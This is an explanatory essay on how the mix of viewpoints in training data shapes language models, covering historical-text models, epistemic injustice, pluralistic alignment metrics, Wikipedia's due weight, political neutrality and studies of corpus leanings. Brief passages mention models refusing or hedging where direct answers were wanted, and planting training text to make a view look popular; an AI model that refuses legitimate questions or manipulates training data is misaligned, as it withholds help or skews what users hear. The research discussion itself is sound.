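*Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes models trained on Polish text from 1800 to 1918, most of it from periodicals. Given the opening "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure in hostile writing of the time. Because that opening invites hostility, Kocur also gave his largest model 2,577 neutral openings. Of the continuations, 320 (about 12 percent) mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged 3 prejudiced.

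At that rate, a little over 1 percent of the neutral continuations would contain prejudice, though three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Automated grading didn't resolve this, because five modern models gave rates from 6 to 40 percent for a similar set. Still, the pattern makes sense for a model that matches its training text. The model has learned the prejudices of the period and expresses them when the context prompts it to, but much of that text was ordinary news. One neutral opening led to reports of a birth, an art exhibition and a rally of Austrian millers.

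*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) gives indirect evidence about talkie. In this psychological experiment, 240 people talked either to talkie or to a current model, GPT-5.5, and guessed its moral verdicts on questions such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can support her. Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much people of 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and only from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants apparently found talkie's answers worse than they had expected of the past. But the researchers chose the 12 questions from about 420 partly because the topics are morally contested, and they point out that talkie's answers don't establish what people in 1930 believed.

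One reason to protect minority and dissenting views is that old text is a skewed sample of old opinion. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took almost 98 percent of their text from a collection of books in Harvard's library, so their sample largely reflects what Harvard bought. The opinions in a model's training text can also be much older than its cutoff date. The essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* reports that the model talkie once named Buchanan as the current president, with Lincoln expected to succeed him.

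Later material can also get into these models. Talkie can describe some details of the Second World War and its aftermath, and Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude, to grade its answers during post-training. Luo and colleagues note that recent social values could leak into such models and would be harder to detect than recent events. If those values have leaked in, the models probably seem more enlightened than their sources were.

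None of these experiments tests a model's views on slavery. The English-language models that Luo and colleagues compare have cutoffs of 1875 or later, a decade or more after the United States abolished slavery. But the experiments show that models trained on a period's text pick up its common prejudices, so text from 1800 would probably have taught a model to defend slavery.

Such a model would also have learned the case against slavery, because abolitionists wrote a great deal. If 5 documents in 100 had opposed slavery, a pretrained model would have opposed it about 5 percent of the time, and far more often when the prompt resembled abolitionist writing. A filter that favored text resembling respectable newspapers might have cut that to 2 percent. An assistant that always gave the majority view would never have opposed slavery. The argument from moral error is therefore a stronger objection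 to assistants that give only the majority view, and to weighting that further reduces dissent, than to training on text in its existing proportions.

The abolitionists are an example chosen with hindsight. Many other nineteenth-century minorities held opinions that later generations also rejected, and a rule that protects dissent protects them all. Today's mainstream text also condemns slavery, so giving it more weight preserves past corrections. These points rule out a general presumption that minorities are correct. Dissent is still worth keeping in the corpus because the next correction will probably start as a minority view, and nobody knows which one. Frequent retraining helps only partly, because a new model can learn a change of opinion only if somebody has already argued for it in text that the developer kept.

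### Who gets heard

In South Carolina in 1860, enslaved people made up more than half of the population, and the law forbade anyone to teach them to write. The view that dominated the state's newspapers was therefore not the one most of its people held. Some critics object to this exclusion more than to any resulting mistake, because it wrongs the people who go unheard.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls such wrongs *epistemic injustice*. Khanna and Li (2025), in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe*, apply her two main forms of it to language models. Testimonial injustice happens when a listener gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Hermeneutical injustice happens when a society lacks the shared concepts a group needs to make sense of its own experience. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment, which many women suffered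 before it had a name.

Khanna and Li consider it testimonial injustice when a system processes Swahili less well than English, because the system in effect treats Swahili speakers as less worth listening to. That stretches the concept, since a model that handles Swahili badly because it was trained on little Swahili text isn't acting on a prejudice. The filters that Stranisci and colleagues tested come closer to testimonial injustice, because some discarded harmless sentences for containing words that people use to describe their identity.

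Hermeneutical injustice applies to a corpus more directly. Activists in New York State named sexual harassment in the mid-1970s. A corpus of newspapers from the decade before would have contained many articles about offices but almost nothing that used the idea. New concepts often first appear in a few documents written by the people who need them. Weighting training data toward mainstream views makes these documents even rarer while the concepts are new and a model has the fewest chances to learn from them.

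The best-known paper to apply these concerns to web text is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. They argue that a very large corpus isn't necessarily diverse. Young people and people in rich countries write more than their share of the web, harassment drives others away from the sites where developers collect text, and filters then remove some of what is left. As a result, models absorb the views of dominant groups. Bender and colleagues also warn of "value lock", in which systems built on older text keep older attitudes in circulation after social movements have changed how people think and speak.

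Even a group that appears in a model's answers may appear only as a stereotype. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025), in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, distinguish *omission*, in which a culture is missing altogether, from *simplification*, in which only a one-dimensional version of it remains. To measure simplification, they generated 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and had annotators mark the themes. Eight of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture most often were in the West, and nine of the ten whose descriptions mentioned it least often were in Africa or Asia. The model mentioned the museums and architecture of African cities less often than those of European cities. It mentioned the economy more often for African cities than for cities on other continents, but it didn't reduce them to their economies, since only 20 percent of their descriptions mentioned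 the economy and 21 percent mentioned culture.

Qadri and colleagues found omissions in 280 answers to people who mentioned interests such as art, museums or spirituality and asked for a city to visit. Eight of the world's 22 regions never came up, including the Caribbean, Central Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, and every recommendation for Northern Europe was London. But asking for one city favours the most popular choice, and a model could have learned a lot about Dakar without ever ranking it first. We therefore can't infer what the training text lacked from these answers, although they do show which places users wouldn't hear about.

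Adding more text is the natural remedy when training data leaves a subject out, but it may do little when the data oversimplifies the subject. In Axios' *AI is ushering in a new era of colonialism*, Aditya Vashistha of Cornell University complains that models often describe all Indian food as rich, aromatic and spicy, though some of it isn't. The web has plenty of English text about Indian food, so the more likely problem is that the cliché appears more often than descriptions of particular regional cuisines.

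Developers who want better text about a group have to decide who speaks for it. Members disagree with one another, and those who write the most may not be typical of the group. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, define legitimate stakeholders as groups that a decision materially affects, for instance in their welfare or rights, or that have a relevant role or responsibility. This definition helps establish that patients have a claim to be heard about a medical chatbot, but it doesn't determine which patients can speak for the rest.

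It may be better to represent a group through separate individual voices than through a single spokesperson. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, has models answer in the manner of, say, an American fashion writer in the 1870s, because a question about what "Victorians" thought invites caricature. Similarly, essays by three deaf teachers who disagree would improve a corpus more than one summary of the deaf point of view.

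Some groups may not want to be in the corpus. Michael Sherbert, an Algonquin fellow at Queen's University in Canada, tells Axios that some Indigenous knowledge is intentionally private, and many other traditions are oral. Respecting such a group can mean leaving its knowledge out, even if the corpus is then less complete. The argument from justice differs here from Mill's, because Mill was thinking of what listeners would lose. It is also narrower. It supports people whom prejudice or exclusion has kept out of the record, but the holders of a rare theory about the pyramids can't claim an injustice merely because few people agree with them.

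### The diversity prediction theorem

Mill's idea that a mistaken opinion can supply what the common one lacks has an exact counterpart for numbers. The social scientist Scott Page (a different Page from the one who expects experts to lose market power) calls it the *diversity prediction theorem*. Suppose several people estimate a quantity and the group's estimate is the average of theirs. Then

group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates.

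In symbols, with *n* estimates *x*<sub>i</sub>, their mean *m* and the true value *t*,

(*m* − *t*)² = (1/*n*) Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *t*)² − (1/*n*) Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *m*)².

The proof starts by splitting each person's error, *x*<sub>i</sub> − *t*, into (*x*<sub>i</sub> − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). When this is squared and averaged over everybody, the cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves the variance plus the group's squared error. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, the result holds for any set of numbers, whether or not the people are competent or independent.

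The table applies it to two groups with a true value of 50, before and after somebody drops the highest estimate.

| Estimates | Mean | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 46, 64 | 50 | 104 | 104 | 0 |
| 40, 46 | 43 | 58 | 9 | 49 |
| 48, 52, 95 | 65 | 678 | 453 | 225 |
| 48, 52 | 50 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The estimate of 64 is the least accurate in its group. Removing it reduces the average individual error, but the group's average goes from exactly right to 7 too low, because 64 was offsetting the other two errors. Adding any third estimate between 43 and 85 would have made the average more accurate than the pair's. In the other group, 48 and 52 already offset each other, so adding 95 makes the average less accurate.

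We can tell these situations apart only if we know the true value. If the true value in the second group were 80, dropping 95 would raise the squared error from 225 to 900. When the true value is 50, the median does fairly well in both groups, with squared errors of 16 and 4, but the first group's mean is exactly right. The theorem also doesn't imply that more variety always helps. A wild guess adds to the variance, but it can add even more to the average individual error, as 95 does.

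A pretrained model that has learned the estimates 40, 46 and 64 equally well will give each about a third of the time rather than average them, so the theorem gives only limited support for protecting minority views. A single answer has an expected squared error of 104, which falls to 58 if the developer removes 64. The outlier is useful only if someone combines many answers, or if the model compares the estimates and works out a better one. This is a reason to keep unusual estimates in the corpus, where a capable model can reason about them, but not to give them to users at random.

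On questions of value, there may be no true number to put into the formula. Suppose three citizens want their country to admit 40,000, 46,000 and 64,000 refugees a year. Anyone can calculate the variance, but both error terms require a correct answer, and people who believe there is one can't look it up. The theorem could help estimate how many refugees the country can house, since that is partly a factual matter. But whether or not her number makes the average more accurate, the citizen who wants 64,000 may have a strong claim to be heard, because the policy affects her family or because she has noticed a duty that the others overlook.

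## Weighting views by population or by evidence

The citizen who wants to admit 64,000 refugees may have a strong claim to be heard, but someone still has to decide how much attention a model gives her view. One rule gives each view attention in proportion to its share of some population. Another gives each view attention according to the evidence for it. Neither rule favours centrist or minority views as such. If 5 percent of people hold a view, the population rule gives it 5 percent of the attention whether it is moderate or extreme, while the evidence rule might give it nearly all or none.

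To compare the rules, suppose the 100 documents in the running example are about closing a city centre to cars. The 70 writers who hold view A expect a closure to reduce shop sales and want to keep the cars. The 25 who hold B expect sales to stay about the same and want a closure with exemptions for residents and disabled drivers. The 5 who hold C expect sales to double and want a complete closure. Suppose also that the best studies support B on sales, and that a survey finds the city's residents split 70, 25 and 5 percent between A, B and C, both on what would happen to sales and on whether to close the centre.

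### Mirroring a population

Developers often train a model towards the answers people prefer on average, which treats disagreement as noise. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) instead defines three ways for a model to reflect that disagreement.

A model has *distributional pluralism* with respect to a population *G* if it is as likely to give each answer as the people in *G* are. In symbols, for every question *x* and answer *y*,

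*P*<sub>model</sub>(*y* | *x*) = *P*<sub>G</sub>(*y* | *x*).

If 100 people separately asked such a model whether to close the city centre, about 70 would hear A, 25 would hear B and 5 would hear C.

*Overton pluralism* means putting all the reasonable answers into one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer "correct" if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is "reasonable" if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window for a question is the set of its reasonable answers, which developers may narrow for reasons such as safety.

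*Steerable pluralism* is the ability to answer faithfully from a requested perspective, such as a school of thought, a culture or a value. If a user asked a steerable model the question about the city centre and told it to put access for disabled people first, its answer would follow from that priority.

These properties suit different uses. A researcher testing a survey before sending it out wants a model that reproduces the spread of opinion. Someone seeking advice is better served by a model that gives the range of reasonable answers, and someone drafting a speech for one side needs a model that can be steered toward that side's views.

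To measure distributional pluralism, researchers compare the model's answers with survey answers. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of respondents who choose answer *i* and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the model's share, the *total variation distance* is

½ Σ |*p*<sub>i</sub> − *q*<sub>i</sub>|.

This is the share of the answers that would have to change for the two to match. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both sets of shares with their midpoint, *m*<sub>i</sub> = (*p*<sub>i</sub> + *q*<sub>i</sub>)/2:

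½ Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> ln(*p*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>) + ½ Σ *q*<sub>i</sub> ln(*q*<sub>i</sub>/*m*<sub>i</sub>).

It runs from 0 for identical shares to about 0.69 for shares with no overlap. The table compares three models with the survey result of 70, 25 and 5 percent.

| Model's answers (A, B, C) | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 75%, 20%, 5% | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 0.05 | 0.018 |
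| 82%, 15%, 3% | 0.12 | 0.010 |

The model in the middle row never gives view C, but it ties for the best score on total variation. It ranks last on Jensen–Shannon, although its score of 0.018 still looks small on a scale that goes up to 0.69. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a similar example of a model with a distance of only 0.1 that leaves out an answer one respondent in ten chose. The paper recommends reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance.

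One proposal for measuring Overton pluralism uses two fractions. Coverage is the share of the views people support that appear in the model's answer. Validity is the share of the views in the answer that people support. If a town's residents support views A, B and C, and a model presents A, B and D, which no resident supports, its coverage and validity are both two thirds. Validity is needed because a model could get full coverage by listing every position imaginable.

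### Which population, and what if it is wrong?

Measuring how far a model's answers are from people's views requires a survey, and the result can change completely depending on who is surveyed. Wu and Bodhwani's taxonomy, which covers work published up to October 2026, therefore classifies research both by the kind of pluralism and by whose judgements are used as the reference. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as an age group.

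A model can match a population's overall views exactly while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, in which 80 percent and 20 percent of people choose some option. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second still gets the overall figure of 50 percent right, so its total variation distance is zero for the whole population but 0.6 for each group.

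Steering a model towards a group can move its answers further from the group's views if the model relies on a stereotype. Suppose the city's shopkeepers split 50, 40 and 10 percent among A, B and C. Without instructions, the model gives the residents' split of 70, 25 and 5, which is 0.20 away from the shopkeepers' split. If it is told to answer as a shopkeeper and gives A 95 percent of the time and B 5 percent, the distance grows to 0.45. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking steered answers against evidence about the group, including on questions where groups hardly differ.

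Dividing survey respondents into smaller groups describes people more precisely but makes the estimates for each group less reliable. If 5 of 100 people in a group choose option C, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2 to 11 percent. A developer who adjusted a model to match the 5 percent exactly would partly be fitting it to sampling error. Respondents also can't choose a view that the survey's writers left out of the options.

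Researchers have studied some of these combinations much more than others. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that specified both a kind of pluralism and a real group of people to compare with. Some works covered several combinations, which gave 38 cases: 18 of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable and 4 of Overton. All four Overton cases used a whole population for comparison, so none of the works tested whether a model covers the range of views within, say, one country's rural population.

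For a general-purpose assistant, choosing a population is harder still. The car-free centre affects commuters from outside the city as well as residents, and a question about the morality of eating meat has no natural population to weight by. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population would be for a system like ChatGPT but don't settle on an answer. A developer could use each user's country, but then people on either side of a border might get different accounts of the same border dispute.

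The other major objection is that a model that mirrors the population can repeat its factual errors. If it mirrors the residents, it tells 70 people in 100 that a closure will hurt the shops, although the best studies contradict this. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that proportional answers repeat common opinions even when these are harmful, and suggest limiting a model to reasonable answers. But an answer can count as reasonable just because it is popular, so a widespread factual error would often be allowed. They also suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. That helps more, provided the model reports the two separately, because the claim that the closure will hurt the shops has plenty of support but little evidence.

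Much of this objection disappears if the model reports the population's views instead of imitating them. "About 70 percent of residents expect sales to fall" is true whatever happens to sales. Wu and Bodhwani make the same distinction between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Mirroring also serves individual users badly on questions of value, because each person hears only one view sampled from the distribution. The five people who hear the case for a complete closure could not know that 95 others heard something else.

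### Following the evidence

Someone who asks how a closure affects shops usually wants to know the actual effect, and a survey of residents isn't much help with that. The best-known alternative to weighting views by population is Wikipedia's rule of *due weight*, which gives a view space according to its support in reliable sources, not how many members of the public believe it.

A majority view, which editors should be able to support easily from standard reference works, gets the most space. A significant minority view, one with prominent supporters whom an editor can name, gets a shorter account that doesn't present it as the majority view's equal. A view held by only a tiny minority normally gets no space in a general article, though it may have its own article. For example, the article on the Earth leaves out the modern belief that the Earth is flat, which another article describes at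 length. Editors are supposed to leave out a tiny-minority view even if it is true, because their job is to report what reliable sources have established.

Due weight therefore reflects new evidence only after the sources do. In 1912 the German scientist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents drift, and most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s. An encyclopedia that gave his idea due weight in 1930 would have described geologists' views accurately but been wrong about whether continents move. In the running example, a model that follows due weight tells users that sales stay about the same if reviews and textbooks already reflect the best studies. If the studies are new and the textbooks still predict a loss, the model leads with A, although B has the better evidence.

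A capable model could instead evaluate the studies itself, and it would sometimes reach the correct view before textbooks were updated. But users would depend on the model's evaluation, which is harder for an outsider to check than a list of references, and a mistake would reach everyone who asked. A sensible compromise is to report the established view and add that recent studies contradict it, with enough detail for users to look them up.

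This rule gives a great deal of power to whoever decides which sources are reliable. Larry Sanger, who drafted an early version of Wikipedia's neutrality policy, objects to how it has changed. Under his January 2002 draft, editors were to represent all sides fairly and not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The later policy calls for representing significant views from reliable sources "proportionately". Sanger thinks Wikipedia shouldn't take sides, and he is right that proportional space can amount to taking one, because a reader who finds ten paragraphs for one view and a sentence for the other knows which one the editors consider credible.

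Still, editors who refused to rank sources would have to give astrologers the same standing as astronomers. Ranking can become circular if editors call a newspaper unreliable because they disagree with its conclusions, then exclude those conclusions because the newspaper is unreliable. Standards that don't depend on the conclusions, such as whether a publication corrects its errors, reduce this risk. Wikipedia's editors also argue about sources on public pages, whereas nobody has to defend the judgement behind a developer's quality filter that scores documents by their resemblance to newswire.

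Evidence can't settle disputes about values, such as how much lost trade a quiet street is worth. If a model gave each view space according to its support in published sources, the balance would largely reflect who gets published. Wikipedia's editors avoid a verdict by attributing opinions to the people who hold them. They are supposed to do this even for widely shared judgements, such as that genocide is evil. But they still have to decide how much space to give each opinion.

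OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave, also covers disputed topics. According to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, in the February 2025 version OpenAI told models to avoid pursuing an agenda, default to objectivity and be willing to explore any perspective. The company has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 29, 2026 version, which reorganises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. The guidance on disputed topics is therefore unlikely to have been reversed, though its wording may differ.

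A default to objectivity presumably leads to B on the sales question, but it gives less guidance on whether to close the centre. OpenAI seems content with that, explaining in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it doesn't want to be the judge of morality. A model that explores any perspective on request has steerable pluralism, but someone who asks "Should we do it?" hasn't requested a perspective, so the model still has to decide what to put in its answer.

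### Neutrality as fair inclusion

Objectivity is a weak guide for such answers because a one-sided answer can consist entirely of true statements, as in the minimum-wage example. Jonathan Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that nobody can "just present the facts" without some way of deciding which facts matter. He also rejects the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind. Training a model to meet that standard would reward it for hiding good arguments, since good arguments sometimes persuade people.

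His alternative is *maximum equal approval*. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly represents their view alongside other views, not whether they agree with it or would have preferred a different one. The best answer is the one with the highest approval rate among those that all sides approve of equally. Suppose 90 percent of opponents of a car-free centre approve of one answer, but only 20 percent of supporters do. A second answer gets 60 percent from both sides and a third gets 30 percent from both. Stray would have the model give the second.

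Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which the main participants in a dispute should agree that an article presents their views accurately. But due weight gives a smaller group less space, whereas equal approval counts every side equally, so a side with 25 percent of the population has as much say as one with 70 percent. Stray defends equal approval by appealing to the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, without claiming that the views are equally good.

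Requiring strictly equal approval can favor an answer that both sides like less. If one answer gets 80 percent approval from opponents and 60 percent from supporters, and another gets 40 percent from both, only the second meets the requirement. It would be better to choose the answer whose lowest approval rate is highest, which here is the first. This keeps the main advantage of Stray's rule, since no answer can win by pleasing one side alone. But a side that is hard to please still largely determines the choice, and Stray notes that partisans tend to see even careful, balanced reporting as hostile. On a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, he thinks the best possible answer might get only 20 percent approval from each side.

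Somebody also has to decide which views count as sides. Stray would include positions that many people hold or that have consequences for many people, and thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit for testing. He admits that this choice can be manipulated, for instance by someone who plants text in the training data to make a position look popular. The choice can also depend on context. A model needn't mention the flat-earth theory to most people who ask about the shape of the Earth. But if a user believes the Earth is flat, Stray would have the model give the best arguments for that view alongside the arguments for a round Earth, which he hopes would be more convincing.

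On the sales question, an answer can win equal approval without hiding the evidence. People who hold A could approve of an answer that explains why many shopkeepers expect losses and then reports that the best studies found none. Stray argues that sides which value accuracy would withhold approval from an answer that omitted important evidence, so the fairest answer should also be one of the most rigorous. That is plausible for people who care about the studies. But if people feel misrepresented by any mention of contrary evidence, the answer they consider fairest can differ from the most accurate one, and a model that optimises approval might soften the findings.

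Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that perfect neutrality cannot be achieved. Like Ceron and colleagues, they regard a moderate position as a position in its own right. They add that staying silent tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and that the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance. They also argue that nobody could verify perfect neutrality, because nobody can foresee all the effects of an answer or fully know the intentions behind it.

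These arguments rule out a perfectly neutral answer, but they don't make all answers equally biased. An answer that omits the case for a closure is less neutral than one that includes it. Fisher and colleagues accept this, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. In a single answer, a model can refuse to respond, offer related information without answering, present all the reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Across its conversations, a system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leanings, or come with documentation of its biases. Finally, users can choose among competing systems with different biases or combine their answers.

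Each method has a drawback. Refusing to answer protects a model from accusations of bias, but it can keep people from learning about their rights, and refusals that fall mostly on one side are themselves biased. Even harmless related information can suggest an answer. If a user asks what share of a budget should go to schools and the model outputs the current share, 30 percent, the user may take this as an endorsement. No system can fully treat all users alike and also reflect each user's leanings. Labelling an answer as biased doesn't stop it from influencing people.

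A model also has to recognise which questions call for several views. Fisher and colleagues wanted models to give direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented multiple viewpoints on 68.8 percent of them. The researchers chose the desired behaviour and call their choices subjective, but developers have to make similar choices.

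### What each rule produces in the running example

The table shows what a model that follows each rule would tell residents about the car-free centre.

| Rule | "What will happen to the shops' sales?" | "Should the city close the centre to cars?" |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional pluralism | Gives A to 70 users in 100, B to 25 and C to 5 | The same shares |
| Overton pluralism | Presents A and B together, and C if 5 percent counts as significant support | Presents A and B together, and C on the same condition |
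| Steerable pluralism | Gives the requested side's forecast; no rule for users who don't request one | Argues from the requested side's values; no rule for other users |
| Due weight | Leads with B if reliable sources have accepted the studies, otherwise with A; leaves C out or mentions it briefly | Attributes each position to its supporters, with space according to published support |
| Maximum equal approval | Explains each recognised side's forecast in terms that side accepts, and can still report that the studies favour B | Gives each recognised side's case in terms that it accepts, whatever the side's size |

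On the sales question, due weight is the only rule that can make B the main answer because of the evidence, and only once the sources reflect that evidence. The other rules include B because people believe it or ask for it. On the second question, due weight loses this advantage, and the rules that put several positions in one answer seem better suited to a resident who hasn't decided. A developer can combine the rules by sorting questions first, so that the model follows the evidence on what a closure does and presents the range of views on whether it is worth doing.

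This division needs care in practice because most political questions involve both facts and values. "Would a car-free centre be good for the city?" depends on sales, air quality and what residents care about. A model that treated the whole question as a matter of opinion would present the false forecast about sales as one more perspective. If it treated the whole question as factual, it might present researchers' own values as findings.

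### Applying a rule to data or to answers

A developer can apply these rules to the training corpus or to the finished model's answers, and the results differ. Distributional pluralism is the easiest to apply to data because pretraining already trains a model to match the proportions in its text. Sorensen and colleagues suggest training on more text from the target population. If a survey found that residents split 50, 40 and 10 percent among views A, B and C, a developer could weight the A documents by about 0.7, the B documents by 1.6 and the C documents by 2. In the simplified corpus where all documents begin the same way, a pretrained model would then match the survey's proportions.

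The evidence rule is a poor way to weight data. If a developer wants B to make up 80 percent of the text because the studies support it, each B document needs a weight of 12, which produces shares of about 19, 80 and 1 percent. The pretrained model still predicts falling sales almost one time in five. Due weight divides the space within one article, so each reader sees both the main view and the minority view, whereas weighting one-sided documents only changes how many readers get each one-sided answer.

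The writers who are right about sales also want a closure with exemptions, so giving their documents extra weight would also make the model produce answers that support that policy more often. The sales studies don't justify this shift, since a resident can accept that the shops would be fine and still want to drive to them. A developer can separate the two questions in the model's answers. The model can report that sales stay about the same, mention that most residents expect otherwise, and then explain why people who accept the forecast still disagree about the closure.

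To give that answer, the model needs training data that includes all three views often enough to learn them, the studies, and some text about how common each view is. The A, B and C documents don't need to be in any particular ratio. If a developer cut the A documents because they are wrong about sales, it would also be harder for the model to explain why so many residents want to keep their cars.

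## What happens when the mix of viewpoints in the data changes

A model needs some text on every view to explain them all, but the ratio between the views may also affect what it says when a user asks for an opinion. In theory it should, because pretraining rewards a model for matching the proportions in its text. But most of that text has nothing to do with politics, and post-training comes afterwards, so the effect on a finished model could be large or negligible. Some researchers compare the opinions in a corpus with the opinions expressed by a model trained on it. Others change the text and check whether the model's answers change too, which gives much better evidence of whether the text is the cause.

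### Counting left and right in six datasets

Ceron and colleagues chose three open models whose training data don't overlap: OLMo 3, Falcon2-11B from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia-12B from the research group EleutherAI. They drew random samples from five of the datasets behind these models, leaving out code and mathematics, and used all of a sixth, smaller dataset. After removing non-English text, they classified the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

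| Dataset | Use | Documents | Left | Right | Left per right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last tenth of pretraining | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example conversations | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
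| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, better and worse answers | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

On average, only 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 2.5 percent of the post-training documents lean left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by the widest margin in the post-training data.

Two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, sorted the text. On 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled, together they had an F1 score of 0.73. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and a perfect score is 1.) They identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones. On 145 documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data, they identified 89 percent of the right-leaning documents and 81 percent of the left-leaning ones. Because they miss more left-leaning text, the real imbalance may be larger than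 the table shows.

It is harder to assess how often the classifier labels neutral documents as left or right, because the 145 documents included no neutral ones. It mislabelled 14 percent of the neutral news articles this way, but its error rate across a whole corpus must be lower, since only about one pretraining document in 20 received a political label. Even a 1 percent error rate on neutral documents, though, would account for a good part of the percentages in columns where most entries are between 1 and 4 percent.

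Of the documents that Ceron and colleagues could match to a news outlet with a known leaning, 80 to 86 percent came from left-leaning outlets. This supports their finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones, but it doesn't show by how much. They counted only articles that the classifier had labelled left or right, and 74 of the 94 outlets on their list lean left, so 79 percent of the articles would come from left-leaning outlets even if every outlet contributed the same number.

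The two sides also differ in the subjects they write about. Both discuss the federal government, climate protection and China, but left-leaning documents more often concern minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A corpus with twice as much left-leaning as right-leaning text may therefore not have the same ratio on a given question.

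The most important limit for the question of centrism is that the neutral group contains both centrist essays and cake recipes. Suppose view A in the running example is on the left, C is on the right and B is between them. The classifier would find 14 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one and put the 25 B documents in the neutral group. If a developer then counted every B document twice, B's share would rise from 25 to 40 percent, but the left-to-right ratio would still be 14 to 1. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much centrist text a corpus contains, or whether adding more would make a model more centrist.

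### Whether models share the leanings of their text

Ceron and colleagues next compared the datasets with the models on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They gave the models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one proposing free childcare for at least three days a week. The researchers worded each statement six ways, including a negation and a reversal, combined each wording with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the answers into a stance on each issue, from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support.

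For the datasets, a further model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged whether each document supports or opposes each policy. With *S* supporting and *O* opposing documents, the dataset's stance is

(*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*).

If 70 documents favour free childcare and 30 oppose it, the stance is 0.4. The formula makes the judgements about individual documents look more certain than they are. When two people labelled 200 documents, their agreement was good on environmental protection but only moderate on restrictive financial policy. On average, about 23 percent of the classifier's labels were wrong.

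Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 means that the two sets of stances rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was above 0.9 for OLMo 3 before post-training and 0.88 for Falcon2. Pythia was the exception at 0.66, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship. Pythia gave many invalid answers, as models without post-training often do.

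A high correlation here means that the model is most supportive on the issues where its training text is most supportive, but the proportions may still differ. If a corpus had stances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and a model trained on it had stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would be far more one-sided than the corpus.

The corpora are also very much alike, which makes it difficult to credit a model's stances to its own training data. The average correlation between the stances of the four pretraining datasets is 0.96. If a model correlates with its own corpus at *r* and that corpus correlates with another at *s*, the model's correlation with the other corpus must be at least

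*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)).

With *r* = 0.88 and *s* = 0.96, the minimum is 0.71, so Falcon2 would look fairly similar to a corpus it was not trained on. The leanings could come from the training corpus or from something that most English-language text and most developers have in common, and eight issues are too few to tell which. Ceron and colleagues describe their result as an association and leave the effects of changing the data to future work.

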